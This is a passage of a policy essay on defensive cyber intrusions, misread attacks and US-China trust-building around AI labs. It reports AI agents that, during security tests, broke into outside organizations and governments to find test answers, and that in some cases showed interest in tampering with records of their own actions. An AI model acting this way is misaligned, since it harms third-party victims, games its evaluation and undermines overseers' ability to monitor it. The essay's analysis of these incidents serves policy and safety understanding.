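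The lawful response looks best to the rival but does the least about the stolen weights. The lab's head of security should still prefer it in most cases, because the thief has probably copied the weights and an agency can't count on finding every copy. The lab's government has a better case for counter-intrusion if it wants to find out whether the thief plans to return.

### When a lab's own agents break in

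In all these responses, a person decides to break in. In 2026, several labs discovered that their AI agents, models that carry out long tasks on a computer by themselves, had entered outside systems without anyone telling them to.

The best-documented victim is Hugging Face, an American company that hosts AI models and data. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on July 16, described an intrusion into its systems by AI agents that took thousands of actions and stole several credentials. The company didn't know which model the agents used. It called the episode a campaign by an "actor" and reported it to the police.

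The agents came from OpenAI. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the company had been testing how well its models could attack software, and the agents went looking for the answers to the test. The test had 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved, and nearly all the tasks the agents discussed with one another were among those 198. OpenAI said no human had directed the intrusion.

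Anthropic then reviewed 141,006 runs of its own tests and found that three Claude models had entered the real systems of three organizations, according to *Anthropic Finds Claude Breached Real Companies During Security Evaluations* (Paganini, 2026). A mistake in setting up the tests had left the models with access to the outside world. The earliest incident dated from April, and Anthropic told the victims on July 27, according to Mexico Business News' *Anthropic Reveals Claude Breached Three Companies*. Two of the three organizations hadn't noticed the intrusions, according to State of AI's *Anthropic Says Claude Models Breached Three Organizations During Cybersecurity Tests*.

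Governments were also victims. In September, Australia's prime minister revealed that OpenAI agents had accessed non-public files on a website run by the country's health system, according to Daily Pakistan's *US Govt Websites targeted by OpenAI’s Rogue AI Agents*. Hall's *OpenAI’s agent hacking Australia is a warning for governments everywhere* describes this as apparently the first case of its kind. An agent also wrote files to an internal government server, and Australia opened a forensic investigation, according to YAC News' *OpenAI's Agents Went Rogue and Broke Into Government Systems Across Three Continents* (2026).

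OpenAI agents also turned up at three US government bodies. Outlook India's *In America, OpenAI's "Rogue" AI Agents Are Now Showing Up* stresses how much these cases differed. At the Securities and Exchange Commission, the agents read public information in unexpected ways. At the Census Bureau, they used credentials they had found online to get data that was already public. At the Department of Education, an agent that appeared to come from OpenAI tried a crude hack and failed. The research group Transluce found that the agents it examined were often trying to answer ordinary research questions.

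### Accident or operation

If one of these agents had entered a Chinese ministry's systems instead, an analyst there would want to know whether the intrusion was an accident or an American intelligence operation, and several of the obvious clues would mislead him.

The skill of an intrusion is little help in judging whether a human directed it, because OpenAI's agents found previously unknown flaws in Hugging Face's software. Careful behavior doesn't point to an accident either. A Hugging Face employee told Fortune that the agent "wasn't trying to break things" but was mapping out what it could do. He was describing a machine absorbed in its task, but a spy preparing for a later attack would behave the same way. Attempts to hide also don't prove that a human was in charge. At least a fifth of OpenAI's agents showed interest in tampering with the records of their own actions, according to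 METR's findings as reported by ChinaTalk.

What the agents took is more informative, at least in some cases. The agents broke into Hugging Face for the answers to a test, which few spies would do. But an agent with a research question may take documents from a ministry, as a spy would. The analyst can use the ministry's own records to reconstruct much of what happened, including what the agent opened, but not why it opened it. Hugging Face reconstructed its intrusion this way, from more than 17,000 recorded events, before it knew whose agents they were.

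The agent's other victims are probably the best clue. An American intelligence agency has no obvious reason to break into the US Census Bureau or an Australian health website. If the analyst learned that the same agents had gotten into dozens of unrelated organizations, many of them American, he should find an accident much more likely. But he can't see that pattern from inside his own ministry, so he has to rely on the lab or other victims to report it. Transluce couldn't clearly attribute some of the wider activity it found to OpenAI.

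He can also watch how the lab behaves afterwards. OpenAI named itself as the source of the Hugging Face intrusion, brought in outside investigators, and later published its technical report in Chinese as well as English. In November, California sued OpenAI over the attack, alleging that the company had lost control of its agents more than 80 times in testing, according to YAC News' *California says OpenAI lost control of its AI agents* (2026). The allegations are unproven, but a company serving as cover for a secret operation would hardly want a lawsuit that could bring its internal records into court.

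Such evidence arrives late. The agents first ran their own code on Hugging Face's servers on July 11, and OpenAI didn't connect the intrusion to its models until July 20. *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026) reports that OpenAI learned it was responsible only when it asked Hugging Face to cancel some credentials and heard that they had already been canceled. If the victim had been a Chinese ministry, Beijing might have asked Washington during those nine days whether an American lab was responsible. OpenAI could have denied it in good faith and then had to admit it a week later, which would have made the denial look like a lie. Anthropic's earliest incident went undetected for even longer, about three months.

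Governments have made this kind of mistake before. In 1998, three teenagers broke into the US military's logistics systems, and Pentagon officials at first blamed Iraq, as Kello recounts.

Chinese state-linked media accepted that the Hugging Face case was an accident. A newspaper published by the science ministry reported that no human had directly instructed the agents to attack, and official social media accounts spread the phrase "OpenAI lost control of its model". This is weak evidence of how Beijing would react to an intrusion into Chinese systems, since the victim was American and the story made an American company look careless.

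Beijing has been far more suspicious when China was the target. In March 2026, a reporter asked China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs about reported talks between the Pentagon and AI companies on automated reconnaissance of Chinese power grids. The ministry's spokeswoman replied that Washington even asks technology companies to serve its "geopolitical, political and military targets" (*Foreign Ministry Spokesperson’s Remarks on the U.S. Using AI to Empower Cyberattacks*, 2026). An official who believes this would be unlikely to accept a lab's explanation that its agent had entered a Chinese power company's systems by mistake.

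He would also have to consider that the excuse might be false. Now that people know such accidents happen, an intelligence agency could pass off a real operation as an accident. Each genuine accident makes that story easier to believe, though there is no evidence that any agency has used it.

These accidents could also turn a lab's defense into counter-intrusion. Suppose the head of security gives an AI agent the lab's login records and asks it to find out where the stolen data went, and the records lead to the rented server. Most of the agents Transluce examined had much more innocent tasks, and some still looked for ways around barriers. If the lab's agent did the same, it could follow the thief into a foreign intelligence service's network before anyone at the lab had asked a lawyer or the government whether it should.

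## Whether states misread defensive intrusions, and what they did next

If a lab's AI agent followed a thief into a foreign intelligence service's network, the service might mistake it for a spy or the start of an attack. Officials have misjudged intrusions before, so the mistake is plausible. There is much less evidence that such mistakes lead to war, because states that found intruders in their networks have nearly always responded mildly. But most known cases happened in peacetime, when leaders had time to investigate.

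### Solar Sunrise and Moonlight Maze

Buchanan's clearest example of a misjudged intrusion is Solar Sunrise, in which Pentagon officials suspected Iraq of intrusions carried out by teenagers. Documents published by the National Security Archive (2023) help explain the mistake. In February 1998, hackers broke into at least 11 unclassified Defense Department systems. At the time, Iraq had barred weapons inspectors from several sites, and the United States was sending about 2,000 Marines and a third aircraft carrier to the Persian Gulf. Investigators found that the hackers had passed through an internet provider in the United Arab Emirates, one of the few gateways into Iraq.

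The culprits were two teenagers in California and an older teenager in Israel who guided them, though Buchanan counts four hackers. Suspecting Iraq was still reasonable, because the military needed the logistics and administrative systems to deploy its forces, and Iraq would have had good reason to attack them.

The suspicion led to no known retaliation. According to DVIDS's *Hamre Acts to Hamper Hackers*, John Hamre, the deputy secretary of defense, said that after about a week officials believed the intruders were probably just hackers, but the foreign connection kept them from being sure. Investigators collected records from Harvard, whose computers the hackers had also used, and the Pacific Command told its staff to install security patches.

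Buchanan's other example, Moonlight Maze, was a huge Russian spying operation against unclassified American networks in the late 1990s. In the roundtable by Nye and colleagues, Buchanan recounts that Hamre told Congress the operation meant the country was "in the middle of a cyber war", and takes this as evidence that victims of espionage often think about it in military terms. Hamre's statement also fits Slayton's warning that officials who describe cyber threats are often asking for money and authority.

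In the first case, officials suspected the wrong culprit, and in the second, an official described spying as war, but neither intrusion was defensive. A direct test of Buchanan's claim would need a case in which a state found an intrusion meant only to protect the intruding country's own networks, and some record of what the state concluded. No such case is publicly known. The NSA's operation against BYZANTINE CANDOR and the Dutch operation against Cozy Bear were at least partly defensive, but there is no public sign that the Chinese or the Russians noticed at the time.

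The claim that states would misread a defensive intrusion is therefore an inference, though a fairly strong one. The Pentagon needed three weeks to find out who was in its systems, and an intruder's purpose is usually harder to establish than their identity.

### Lindsay's reasons to expect restraint

Lindsay accepts that states have reasons to break into each other's networks, but he doubts that this pushes them toward war. States hit by disruptive attacks or large spying campaigns have done nothing, imposed sanctions or responded with limited covert action. He thinks this is partly because governments choose hacking when they want to gain something from a rival without provoking a military response.

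Lindsay thinks discovering an intruder can also make a state more cautious. If the state learns that its rival has a decisive advantage or cares more about the dispute, it may concede rather than fight a war it expects to lose. An intruder who can read a rival's secrets also has reason to be cautious, since he won't want to risk that access on an attack that might fail and reveal his methods.

Lindsay's historical example is the Cold War, when the superpowers spied aggressively on each other and worked hard to catch each other's spies. He believes each side learned from this what the other cared about, which helped both avoid more damaging contests. When the Soviets detected American spying on their nuclear forces, for example, they learned about their own strategic weaknesses. States may similarly have to accept constant conflict in cyberspace to have stability elsewhere.

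This is a good explanation of why most intrusions don't lead to war, but it doesn't show that spying prevented one. The superpowers' nuclear weapons gave them a strong reason to avoid war in any case.

Beckerman (2022), in *Is there a cyber security dilemma?*, goes further than Lindsay and concludes that no such dilemma exists. She argues that a cyberattack reveals too little about a rival's aims and abilities for the victim to know what to arm against. Her main example is Shamoon, the 2012 attack that wiped computers at the Saudi oil company Aramco. Iran and Saudi Arabia were already bitter rivals and on opposite sides of proxy conflicts, yet the Iranian attack did not lead to fighting between them. As the one exception, she thinks an attack that threatens a foreign leader's political survival might provoke an unexpectedly strong response.

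She has better evidence against escalation to conventional war than against an arms race in hacking. According to War on the Rocks, after the NSA's spying became public, many countries announced cyber-warfare units and even basic talks on cybersecurity collapsed. The theory of the security dilemma predicts this response in kind. But these governments were reacting to American spying in general, so their behavior is weak evidence of how they would treat a defensive intrusion.

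### Wargames and surveys

Some of Lindsay's evidence for restraint comes from Jacquelyn Schneider, who analyzed six wargames held at the Naval War College between 2011 and 2016. In each game, 150 to 200 American officials and experts had to resolve an international crisis and could use any instrument of government power. The adversary and the severity of the crisis varied by game.

Schneider reports in *What War Games Tell Us About the Use of Cyber Weapons* that in five of six war games, players launched cyberattacks only after conventional weapons had caused destruction. They were more willing to put nuclear forces on alert than to launch a cyberattack, and some feared that a cyberattack could lead to nuclear war. In all six games, the American side or its allies suffered large cyberattacks, and the American side never retaliated, although the organizers had told the players who was responsible.

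These players knew they were under attack and by whom, so the games don't test whether they would have misread a defensive intrusion. But players who hold back after a destructive attack would presumably also hold back after finding a spy.

It is less clear that other governments would do the same. Schneider couldn't determine why her players were so cautious. Hacking may provoke less fear and anger than a bombing does, which would probably be true in any country. Or American players may be calm because their country can rely on overwhelming military and economic power, in which case a weaker state might react differently.

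The Monkey Cage's *Frankly, the United States is under attack* (2018) describes a separate set of games in which players acting as leaders in Beijing preferred to wait, gather more intelligence and lobby other governments. In the researchers' online survey of 800 people, 52% chose to de-escalate, 30% chose minor diplomatic or economic escalation, and 18% chose a more aggressive offensive response. The Beijing result is encouraging, but the players may not have thought as Chinese leaders would.

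Public opinion can push a government to retaliate or hold it back. Kreps and Schneider asked Americans about a hypothetical attack that killed thousands of their fellow Americans. According to Good Authority, 42% were willing to retaliate with airstrikes after a cyberattack, 55% after a conventional attack, and 62% after a nuclear one.

Americans were similarly divided over a real case of espionage. The SolarWinds hack was a large operation, blamed on Russia, that mainly stole information. *American Public Reticent to Retaliate Against SolarWinds Hack*, in The National Interest, reports a poll of 2,500 Americans taken after the hack was discovered. Just over 57% preferred sanctions, a public denunciation or no response at all, while 42% wanted to strike back with cyber or physical operations.

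In an experiment with 2,025 Americans, *Cyberattacks and public opinion* (2024) found less support for retaliation when the culprit's identity was less certain, though the effect depended on which country was suspected and on the respondent's political party. Doubt about an intruder's purpose may not have the same effect, because a government that knows the NSA is in its network, but not why, still knows whom to retaliate against.

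### Intrusions discovered during a crisis

Buchanan replied to Lindsay that the evidence was mixed. He agreed that no state had responded to a cyberattack with a military strike and that the vast majority of hacking stays well below the level of war. The rare exceptions, such as Israel's 2019 airstrike on Hamas hackers, have been limited attacks on armed groups. But Buchanan feared that a state would one day misread an intrusion during a crisis, when its leaders might show less restraint. He added that new leaders can change how a government perceives hacking.

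One of Schneider's games supports him on leaders. In the only game where players used cyberattacks early, the leader of the American side was unusually willing to take risks and followed the cyberattacks with a large conventional offensive.

A rough calculation shows why the peaceful record doesn't settle how likely an intrusion is to provoke a military strike during a crisis. Nye cites a count of almost 200 state-sponsored attacks by early 2018. If each had the same independent chance of provoking a strike, and that chance was above about 1.5%, at least one strike would have been at least 95% likely, so the true chance is probably lower. But if only ten of the attacks came to light during a military crisis (an invented number), ten peaceful outcomes would not rule out a chance as high as 26% per incident, by the same standard.

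*The Escalation Inversion and Other Oddities of Situational Cyber Stability* (2020) likewise argues that the effect of hacking depends on the circumstances. In calm periods, hacking relieves pressure by giving leaders a nonlethal option, but the risks can change quickly when relations between states change.

The worst case involves nuclear weapons. During a conventional war, a state might find spying, or malware that had spread by accident, in its nuclear systems and conclude that an enemy was trying to disable them. *Cyber Warfare & Inadvertent Escalation* warns that the state could then feel pressure to use its weapons before it lost them. Recent wars make such a mistake easier to imagine. SIPRI (2026), the Stockholm peace research institute, cites the India–Pakistan conflict and Israel's operations in Iran in 2025 as examples of fighting that increasingly combines conventional and cyber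 operations.

Schneider later helped run an experiment that comes close to testing this fear. *Hacking Nuclear Stability* (Schneider, Schechter and Shaffer, 2023) describes a game in which 580 players, in 115 teams, acted as the cabinet of a nuclear-armed state. In the first scenario, an equally strong neighbor stirs up a revolt in a disputed region and claims the territory. In the second, the neighbor invades and mobilizes its nuclear forces.

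The researchers randomly gave some teams secret access that could disable the neighbor's nuclear command system. They warned some teams that the neighbor had the same access to the teams' systems. Other teams received both the access and the warning, or neither.

| What the team knew | Put nuclear forces on alert in the first scenario | Used nuclear weapons in the second scenario |
|---|---|---|
| Neither side had access | 28% | 0% |
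| Only the neighbor had access | 28% | 0% |
| Only the team had access | 41% | 21% |
| Both sides had access | 38% | 11% |

The vulnerable teams did not rush to strike first. Among players whose team was vulnerable and had no access of its own, 60% in the first scenario and 48% in the second said the vulnerability made them more restrained about nuclear weapons. Some doubted that their weapons would still work. Teams with access to the neighbor's system took greater risks, perhaps because they trusted that access too much.

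Vulnerability still led some teams to let junior commanders or automated systems launch nuclear weapons. They did this to protect their ability to retaliate, but it made an accidental launch more likely.

These results count against the simplest version of Buchanan's fear, in which a frightened victim retaliates. They also suggest a danger he emphasized less, that an intruder may become reckless. An agency that entered a rival's network to watch a thief could be tempted in a crisis to use the same access to attack.

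The evidence has limits. With only 115 teams across four groups, each percentage depends on few decisions. About 71% of the players were American, no opponent responded to their moves, and the organizers told them plainly what the neighbor's access could do. A real government would have to work that out for itself, possibly in a few hours.

*A Playbook for Winning the Cyber War*, by Harding and Dickson, found in more recent games about deadly cyberattacks that American policymakers had no coherent framework for thinking about such conflicts. We therefore can't assume that the United States has a settled policy of restraint.

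### What China has said and done

In public, China has mostly responded to American cyber operations with accusations. The Ministry of State Security's 2025 complaint about the national time center described the alleged NSA operation as an attack, not ordinary spying. This is doubtful support for Buchanan, because the ministry may not have misread the operation. If the accusation is true, the intrusion was probably not defensive, since a timekeeping center would be an odd place to look for Chinese hackers.

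Chinese officials have been just as critical of the Pentagon's reported talks with AI companies and of the American warning about distillation. But when the Commerce Ministry threatened countermeasures over distillation, it also offered talks. This combination of public anger and practical restraint is close to what Lindsay would expect.

None of these complaints was about how labs guard their weights, so they aren't direct evidence of whether Beijing sees an air gap or staff vetting as a threat. It also isn't publicly known how Chinese officials privately judge American hunt forward missions on allies' networks.

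Silence about defensive intrusions would also be weak evidence that China has never found one. A security service that discovers an American intruder may prefer to watch him or feed him false information, which it could no longer do after a public complaint. Complaining might also force the service to explain what its own hackers had been doing on the machine he entered.

### Whether AI raises the stakes

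There is no public case of a government discovering an intrusion made to protect an AI lab, so predicting how a government would react requires extrapolating from cases with different stakes.

Some of that evidence is reassuring. Copying or deleting model weights kills nobody, and most Americans in Kreps and Schneider's survey opposed airstrikes or were unsure about them even after a hypothetical cyberattack that killed thousands. James Fearon, in the collection by Kreps and colleagues, doubts that even artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can do most tasks as well as people can, would overturn nuclear deterrence. He argues that it would not let a state reliably destroy a well-prepared rival's nuclear weapons or block every missile. If he is right, a country that fell behind in AI would still be very dangerous to attack, and its leaders would have less reason to panic over an intrusion.

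States might panic anyway, because stability depends on what leaders believe about AI, whether or not they are right, as Mueller points out in the same collection. A government that thought a rival was about to gain the ability to disarm it might attack first, even if it was wrong. Kreps, unlike some other contributors, expects the greatest danger in a long period of uncertainty before AGI arrives, when states can only guess at each other's progress. A defensive intrusion discovered during that period could easily look like preparation for sabotage.

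Beckerman's exception for threats to a leader's political survival could also matter here, because leaders who believed a rival's AI could end their rule might see an intrusion into their own AI program as such a threat.

AI therefore probably makes a misread intrusion more dangerous than the historical record suggests, but mainly if leaders think the technology will soon be decisive. If leaders still expected a long competition, a foreign service that found American code on its machines would probably treat it as espionage, remove it, and either complain or keep quiet. In 1998, Pentagon officials took about a week to conclude that Iraq was probably not behind the intrusions, and they had time to wait. A government that expected to fall permanently behind within weeks might not think it had time to wait.

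## How a lab or its government can show that a measure is protective

Leaders who have only days to interpret an intrusion will rely mostly on what they already believe about the other side. A lab or government that wants a rival to see its measures as protective therefore has to supply the evidence before a crisis. Buchanan's book recommends three remedies, which Slayton summarizes in the roundtable by Nye and colleagues. States should improve their basic defenses so that fewer break-ins succeed. The most capable states should build trust with one another. States should also make sacrifices that improve everyone's network security, such as allowing stronger encryption and disclosing zero-days so that software makers can fix them.

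Slayton notes that Buchanan also argues, a few chapters earlier, that arms control agreements, defensive doctrines and unilateral restraint fail to solve the problem in cyberspace. The two positions may be compatible, because a lying state could announce a defensive doctrine while giving up almost nothing, but it would lose a weapon if it released a zero-day.

### Why a signal must cost an aggressor more

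Suppose a government values a rival's trust at 10 points (an invented number) and can win it by taking some visible step. The government will take the step only if the step's downsides add up to less than 10 points.

| Cost to a protective government | Cost to an aggressive government | Who takes the step | What the rival learns |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3 | Both | Nothing |
| 15 | 15 | Neither | Nothing |
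| 3 | 15 | Only the protective one | Which kind of government it faces |

A step can therefore be very expensive and still prove nothing. To prove anything, it has to be expensive mainly for someone who plans to attack. Even then, an aggressor may pay if deception is valuable enough. If a rival's trust would let the aggressor prepare a surprise attack, he might value that trust at 20 and spend 15 to get it.

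A step that a rival can easily see isn't necessarily reassuring either. Defense One recounts a 2017 newspaper report that the United States had begun planting code in sensitive Russian systems in response to Russian interference in the 2016 US election, and meant Russia to find the code as a warning against further interference. The code may have deterred Russia, but an aggressive government would have planted it just as willingly, so it couldn't have shown Russia that US aims were defensive.

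### Defenses that leave less reason to intrude

Good security of a lab's own systems is a poor signal by this test, since any lab would want it. But it does reduce the need for defensive intrusions, as Buchanan expected.

Strong defenses at a lab also make it harder to excuse intrusions elsewhere as protective. If a lab keeps its weights on an isolated network with a tight cap on outgoing data, and a Chinese ministry still finds American code on its systems, its analysts have better grounds to doubt that the intruder came to protect the weights. Such defenses should make intrusions rarer and the remaining ones easier to interpret.

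The usual objection is cost. If only one company pays for the strictest security, it could fall behind its competitors, and Buchanan told Defense One that domestic politics had kept the United States from raising security standards in the private sector. Gekker and colleagues propose public investment in measures that companies can't justify commercially. That would help cover the cost, but it would also tie the labs more closely to the government. A better reply is that a lab needs most of these defenses anyway to prevent theft, so any reassurance they give a rival adds little to the cost.

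Strengthening encryption is better evidence of protective intent because it also protects the targets of a state's own spying. The closest equivalent for AI labs would be to publish their security methods in enough detail for Chinese labs to adopt them. This would hurt a government that planned to steal from or sabotage Chinese labs much more than one that only wanted to protect its own labs. The draft SL5 standard is already public, but it is little evidence of Washington's intentions because a nonprofit wrote it.

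American officials could object, correctly, that well-protected Chinese labs would be harder to watch. The step would be credible for the same reason, but a government that badly wants to know how far its rival has got may decide that it would give up too much intelligence.

### Published rules, audits and renunciations

A lab can also publish rules for its own conduct. The head of security in the earlier example could announce which protections her lab uses, how long it keeps information about foreign users, and when it passes an attacker's address to a government agency. She would have to consider what a thief could learn from them. The answers in the table are judgements.

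| What the lab publishes | What an outsider could check | What a thief would gain |
|---|---|---|
| It keeps the weights on an air-gapped network | Inspectors could trace the cables | Little, since he would soon find out |
| It caps outgoing data at a stated speed | Inspectors could test the hardware | An estimate of how long he must stay hidden |
| Two people must approve any copying of the weights | Auditors could sample the approval records | The knowledge that he needs two recruits, but not their names |
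| It uses decoys | Very little, unless the lab reveals where they are | A reason to doubt what he steals |
| It never enters other people's systems | Contracts and records, but not a secret operation | Assurance that the lab won't pursue him |

In most rows, the lab can describe the protection without weakening it much. For example, a thief who knows that copying the weights takes 12 days still needs 12 days to copy them. The lab should withhold details that would help a thief get around a protection, such as the locations of the decoys or the names of the people who approve copying.

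A lab that describes its defenses in detail but leaves out its work with intelligence agencies could make a rival more suspicious of that work. According to Slayton, Buchanan thought the most dangerous situation was one in which states know something about each other's capabilities but remain very uncertain. The lab could at least list the subjects it won't discuss and explain why.

A lab could also publish rules that it doesn't follow, so outsiders need to audit it. The experts Gekker and colleagues consulted ranked methods for auditing AI companies and their systems seventh in importance among security priorities. The paper calls for developing such methods, which suggests that labs can't yet buy a standard audit. Some of its writers work for Irregular, a company that sells audits to labs. They disclosed this, and RAND had independent reviewers check the paper for bias.

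It is harder to find an auditor whom both sides trust. Beijing has little reason to believe an American firm that the lab pays, and the lab can't let Chinese officials study its defenses. Specialists from a third country might be acceptable if they reported only whether the lab met each published rule. They would still learn secrets a spy would want, so the lab would have to vet them, and that vetting might make Beijing distrust them.

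An audit also goes out of date. A lab that can switch on SL5 within six months could change most of its security between annual inspections. Instruments that report continuously, such as a sealed meter on the outgoing link, would solve part of this problem if both sides trusted them.

The last row of the table is a promise not to hack back. Such a promise meant little while the law barred every company from doing so. Now a lab that publicly refused to join the new federal program for vetted companies, or to sell leads to the program's members, would be giving up something an aggressive lab might want.

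No inspection can prove that a lab has kept a promise never to break into other people's systems. The promise still has some value, because a lab that broke it would depend on the silence of every employee who knew. Making the promise would also do little to help someone who steals from the lab, since a thief has more reason to fear being pursued by the government. The lab would also have to say what it will do when one of its AI agents breaks the promise by accident, as several have. A commitment to tell the victim quickly would be more believable than a claim that it will never happen again.

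But a lab can't make promises for its government. Beijing would learn much more from a renunciation by Washington, though it couldn't reliably check it, and Washington is unlikely to offer one. A narrower commitment might be feasible. Congress could require that any addresses labs report go to a civilian agency, which could use them only to warn victims and ask hosting companies to shut servers down. Officials could secretly break such a law, but they couldn't openly reverse it as quickly as a policy, and a rival would have some warning if Congress set out to repeal it.

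### Project Glasswing

AI has changed flaw disclosure more than any of Buchanan's other remedies. In 2017 he called zero-days rare, though Slayton noted that some experts would disagree. Anthropic claims that its Claude Mythos model has since found thousands of serious flaws in every major operating system and web browser, according to ITPro's *Anthropic lets Glasswing partners publicly share Mythos flaws*.

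In April 2026 Anthropic started Project Glasswing, in which selected organizations use the unreleased preview version of Mythos to find and fix flaws. Quartz (2026) reported that Anthropic committed up to $100 million in usage credits and considered Mythos better at finding and exploiting flaws than all but the most skilled people.

About 50 organizations took part at first, including Apple, Google, Microsoft, Amazon's cloud business and the security company CrowdStrike. They used the model to scan their own code. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) reported on June 2 that they had found more than 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity and that about 150 more organizations would join.

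When a partner scans its own code, the people who can fix a flaw learn of it first. Anthropic withholds the details until most users have had time to install the fix, because attackers could use those details against anyone who hadn't. The partners originally had to keep their findings confidential, but within about a month Anthropic allowed them to publish.

Everyone who uses the repaired software benefits, including Chinese ministries that run American operating systems or browsers. Any American agency that wanted to enter those ministries' systems through the same flaws loses that means of access.

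Rivals don't get the model, though, and they don't hear about a flaw before it is fixed. Anthropic doesn't sell Claude in China, and none of the partners that ITPro names is Chinese, so software written and used mainly in China probably isn't searched for flaws. A Chinese analyst could point out that Glasswing leaves those programs as vulnerable as before, while an American company holds a model that could presumably find their flaws.

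### Repair or stockpile?

A list of flaws awaiting repair looks exactly like a stockpile of weapons, and it can grow very long without any bad intent. Suppose a model finds 1,000 flaws a month and makers take three months on average to fix each one. The list will contain about 3,000 flaws at any time. If the makers can fix only 600 a month, a list that starts empty will grow by 400 a month and reach 4,800 after a year.

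The number of flaws found, which is the figure Anthropic has publicized most, is therefore better evidence to a rival of the model's abilities than of the company's intentions. The company would give better evidence of a protective purpose by publishing the share of flaws repaired, the time each repair took, and which government agencies, if any, learned of flaws before they were repaired. Anthropic says it worked closely with the US government before expanding the project. This may mean only that it asked for advice, but an analyst in Beijing who has read about the labs' backlogs of flaws can't be sure.

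The most serious objection is that a government could appear generous by releasing nearly all the flaws it finds while keeping the best. If it withheld 1% of 10,000 flaws, it would still have 100 to use as weapons, and the public would see 9,900 repaired. AI makes this deception easier. When zero-days were scarce, a government that released one gave up something hard to replace, but an aggressor whose model finds hundreds more each month can easily replace it. Each released flaw is therefore probably a weaker signal than it was when Buchanan made his recommendation.

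The 9,900 repairs close holes in Chinese networks as well as American ones, whatever the motive behind them, so a rival who doesn't trust Anthropic at all is still safer after installing them. Keeping the other 100 flaws secret is also risky for whoever holds them. Defense One noted in 2017 that ransomware apparently using stolen NSA tools had spread around the world twice in two months.

A lab could make it harder for itself to withhold flaws secretly by keeping a public log. It would publish a cryptographic fingerprint of its report on each flaw the day it finds the flaw. The fingerprint is a short string that a computer calculates from the report's text. Nobody can work out the flaw from the fingerprint, but once the lab publishes the report, anyone can check that the two match. If the log held 1,000 fingerprints and a year later the lab had published only 950 of the reports, outsiders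 could ask about the other 50. The log couldn't show that the lab had recorded every flaw, or that no intelligence officer had read a report before the flaw was fixed.

A more convincing step would be to search widely used Chinese software for flaws and report them to its makers. An agency that planned to attack China would be reluctant to give up those flaws, while a lab concerned only with its own protection would lose little by reporting them. American officials might object that Chinese companies must report new flaws to their government, which could use them before anyone repaired them. This is a good reason to leave out software that is also common in America, but a weak reason to leave out programs that hardly anyone outside China runs, because their flaws mostly endanger Chinese users.

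There is little evidence of how Chinese officials see Glasswing. *Hephaestus* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), a paper from a cybersecurity institute of the Chinese Academy of Sciences, describes Mythos as a model whose "offensive cyber capability was strong enough to warrant restricted release". It doesn't accuse Anthropic of hoarding flaws, but it cites Mythos as one reason to build an AI system that does both offensive and defensive cybersecurity research. One academic paper doesn't show what Beijing thinks, but it suggests that even a project devoted to repair can encourage others to build similar abilities.

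### The US-China incident channel

Buchanan's remaining remedy is trust between the most capable states, which labs can do little to build. He observed that governments eventually reached some shared understanding of what nuclear weapons and missile shields meant but have agreed on very little about cyber weapons.

On September 25, 2026, after Xi Jinping's visit to Washington, the White House announced a US-China dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and a separate "bilateral communication channel" for AI incidents, according to Khaleej Times' *US, China to set up 'communication channel' for AI incidents* (2026). On November 10, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the dialogue was meant to "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems". He also expected the two sides to exchange methods for testing advanced models, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed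 on AI cooperation and competition* (2026).

A week later, officials still hadn't said publicly who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert (EconoTimes, *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear*, 2026).

When Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on November 19, Xi called for more communication and coordination on AI's safety risks, according to Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026). The next day Trump announced that the two countries would set up "joint guardrails", but KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) reported that nobody had explained what these would be or when they would come. Bessent said the leaders had also agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed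 that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). That promise would be hard to verify, because an outsider can't see whether an officer considered a decision or just approved what the software proposed.

There is no public sign yet that the incident channel is working. The two governments may want to avoid accidents, but neither is acting as though it trusts the other. Three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the US Commerce Department restricted remote access to advanced chips, and two Chinese ministries objected. In the interview about the military agreement, Bessent also called America's technological lead the best defense against "dangerous" Chinese models.

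The channel could be useful even without much trust. Paul Triolo told VOA (*US, China plan AI incident channel*) that the two governments would likely use it if an AI agent gained unauthorized access to websites or other internet resources in either country. Both governments would first have to make their companies report serious incidents, and then agree on how serious an incident must be before one government tells the other. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expected them to focus on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental attack that shuts down a hospital.

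Chan's threshold would leave out the cases in which defense is most likely to be mistaken for attack. An agent that quietly copies documents from a Chinese ministry does no physical damage, but its activity looks like espionage. If the governments want to prevent misunderstandings, they should report unauthorized access to government systems even when it causes no physical damage.

A government could also use the channel to pass off a spying operation as a runaway agent. This objection is strongest when the victim has already found the intruder, because the government then loses nothing by making the excuse. It is much weaker if the warning comes before the victim finds the intruder. A spy agency that told Beijing about an undiscovered intrusion would lose its access, whereas a lab with a runaway agent would mainly suffer embarrassment. An early warning is therefore the kind of signal Buchanan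 wanted, since an aggressor would lose more by sending it than an honest government would.

A quick answer may be wrong, because a lab may not yet know what its own agents have done, as the Hugging Face case showed. If Beijing asks an American official about an intrusion, the official would do better to say that the labs are checking and give a date for the next answer than to pass on an early denial.

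The channel is less suited to deliberate counter-intrusion. A government that had entered a foreign intelligence service's computers to look for stolen weights would be unlikely to report it, because the operation depends on staying hidden. Beijing could ask whether a piece of code was American, but Washington would probably refuse to answer, and it might refuse whether or not the code was protective. The channel could still carry advance notice of purely defensive changes. If a lab was about to seal its network and move its staff into shielded rooms, its government could say so and explain what the lab was guarding against. This would confirm that the lab had something new to protect, but the rival's spies would probably notice the change anyway.

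Triolo thought that the channel could stay useful when relations were tense, but that its survival would depend on how the two sides protected sensitive information. A lab will resist reporting an accident if the report would show a rival how its models work or where its defenses failed. The first alert can leave those details out, because the victim can search its own records if it knows which addresses the agent used and when it was active.
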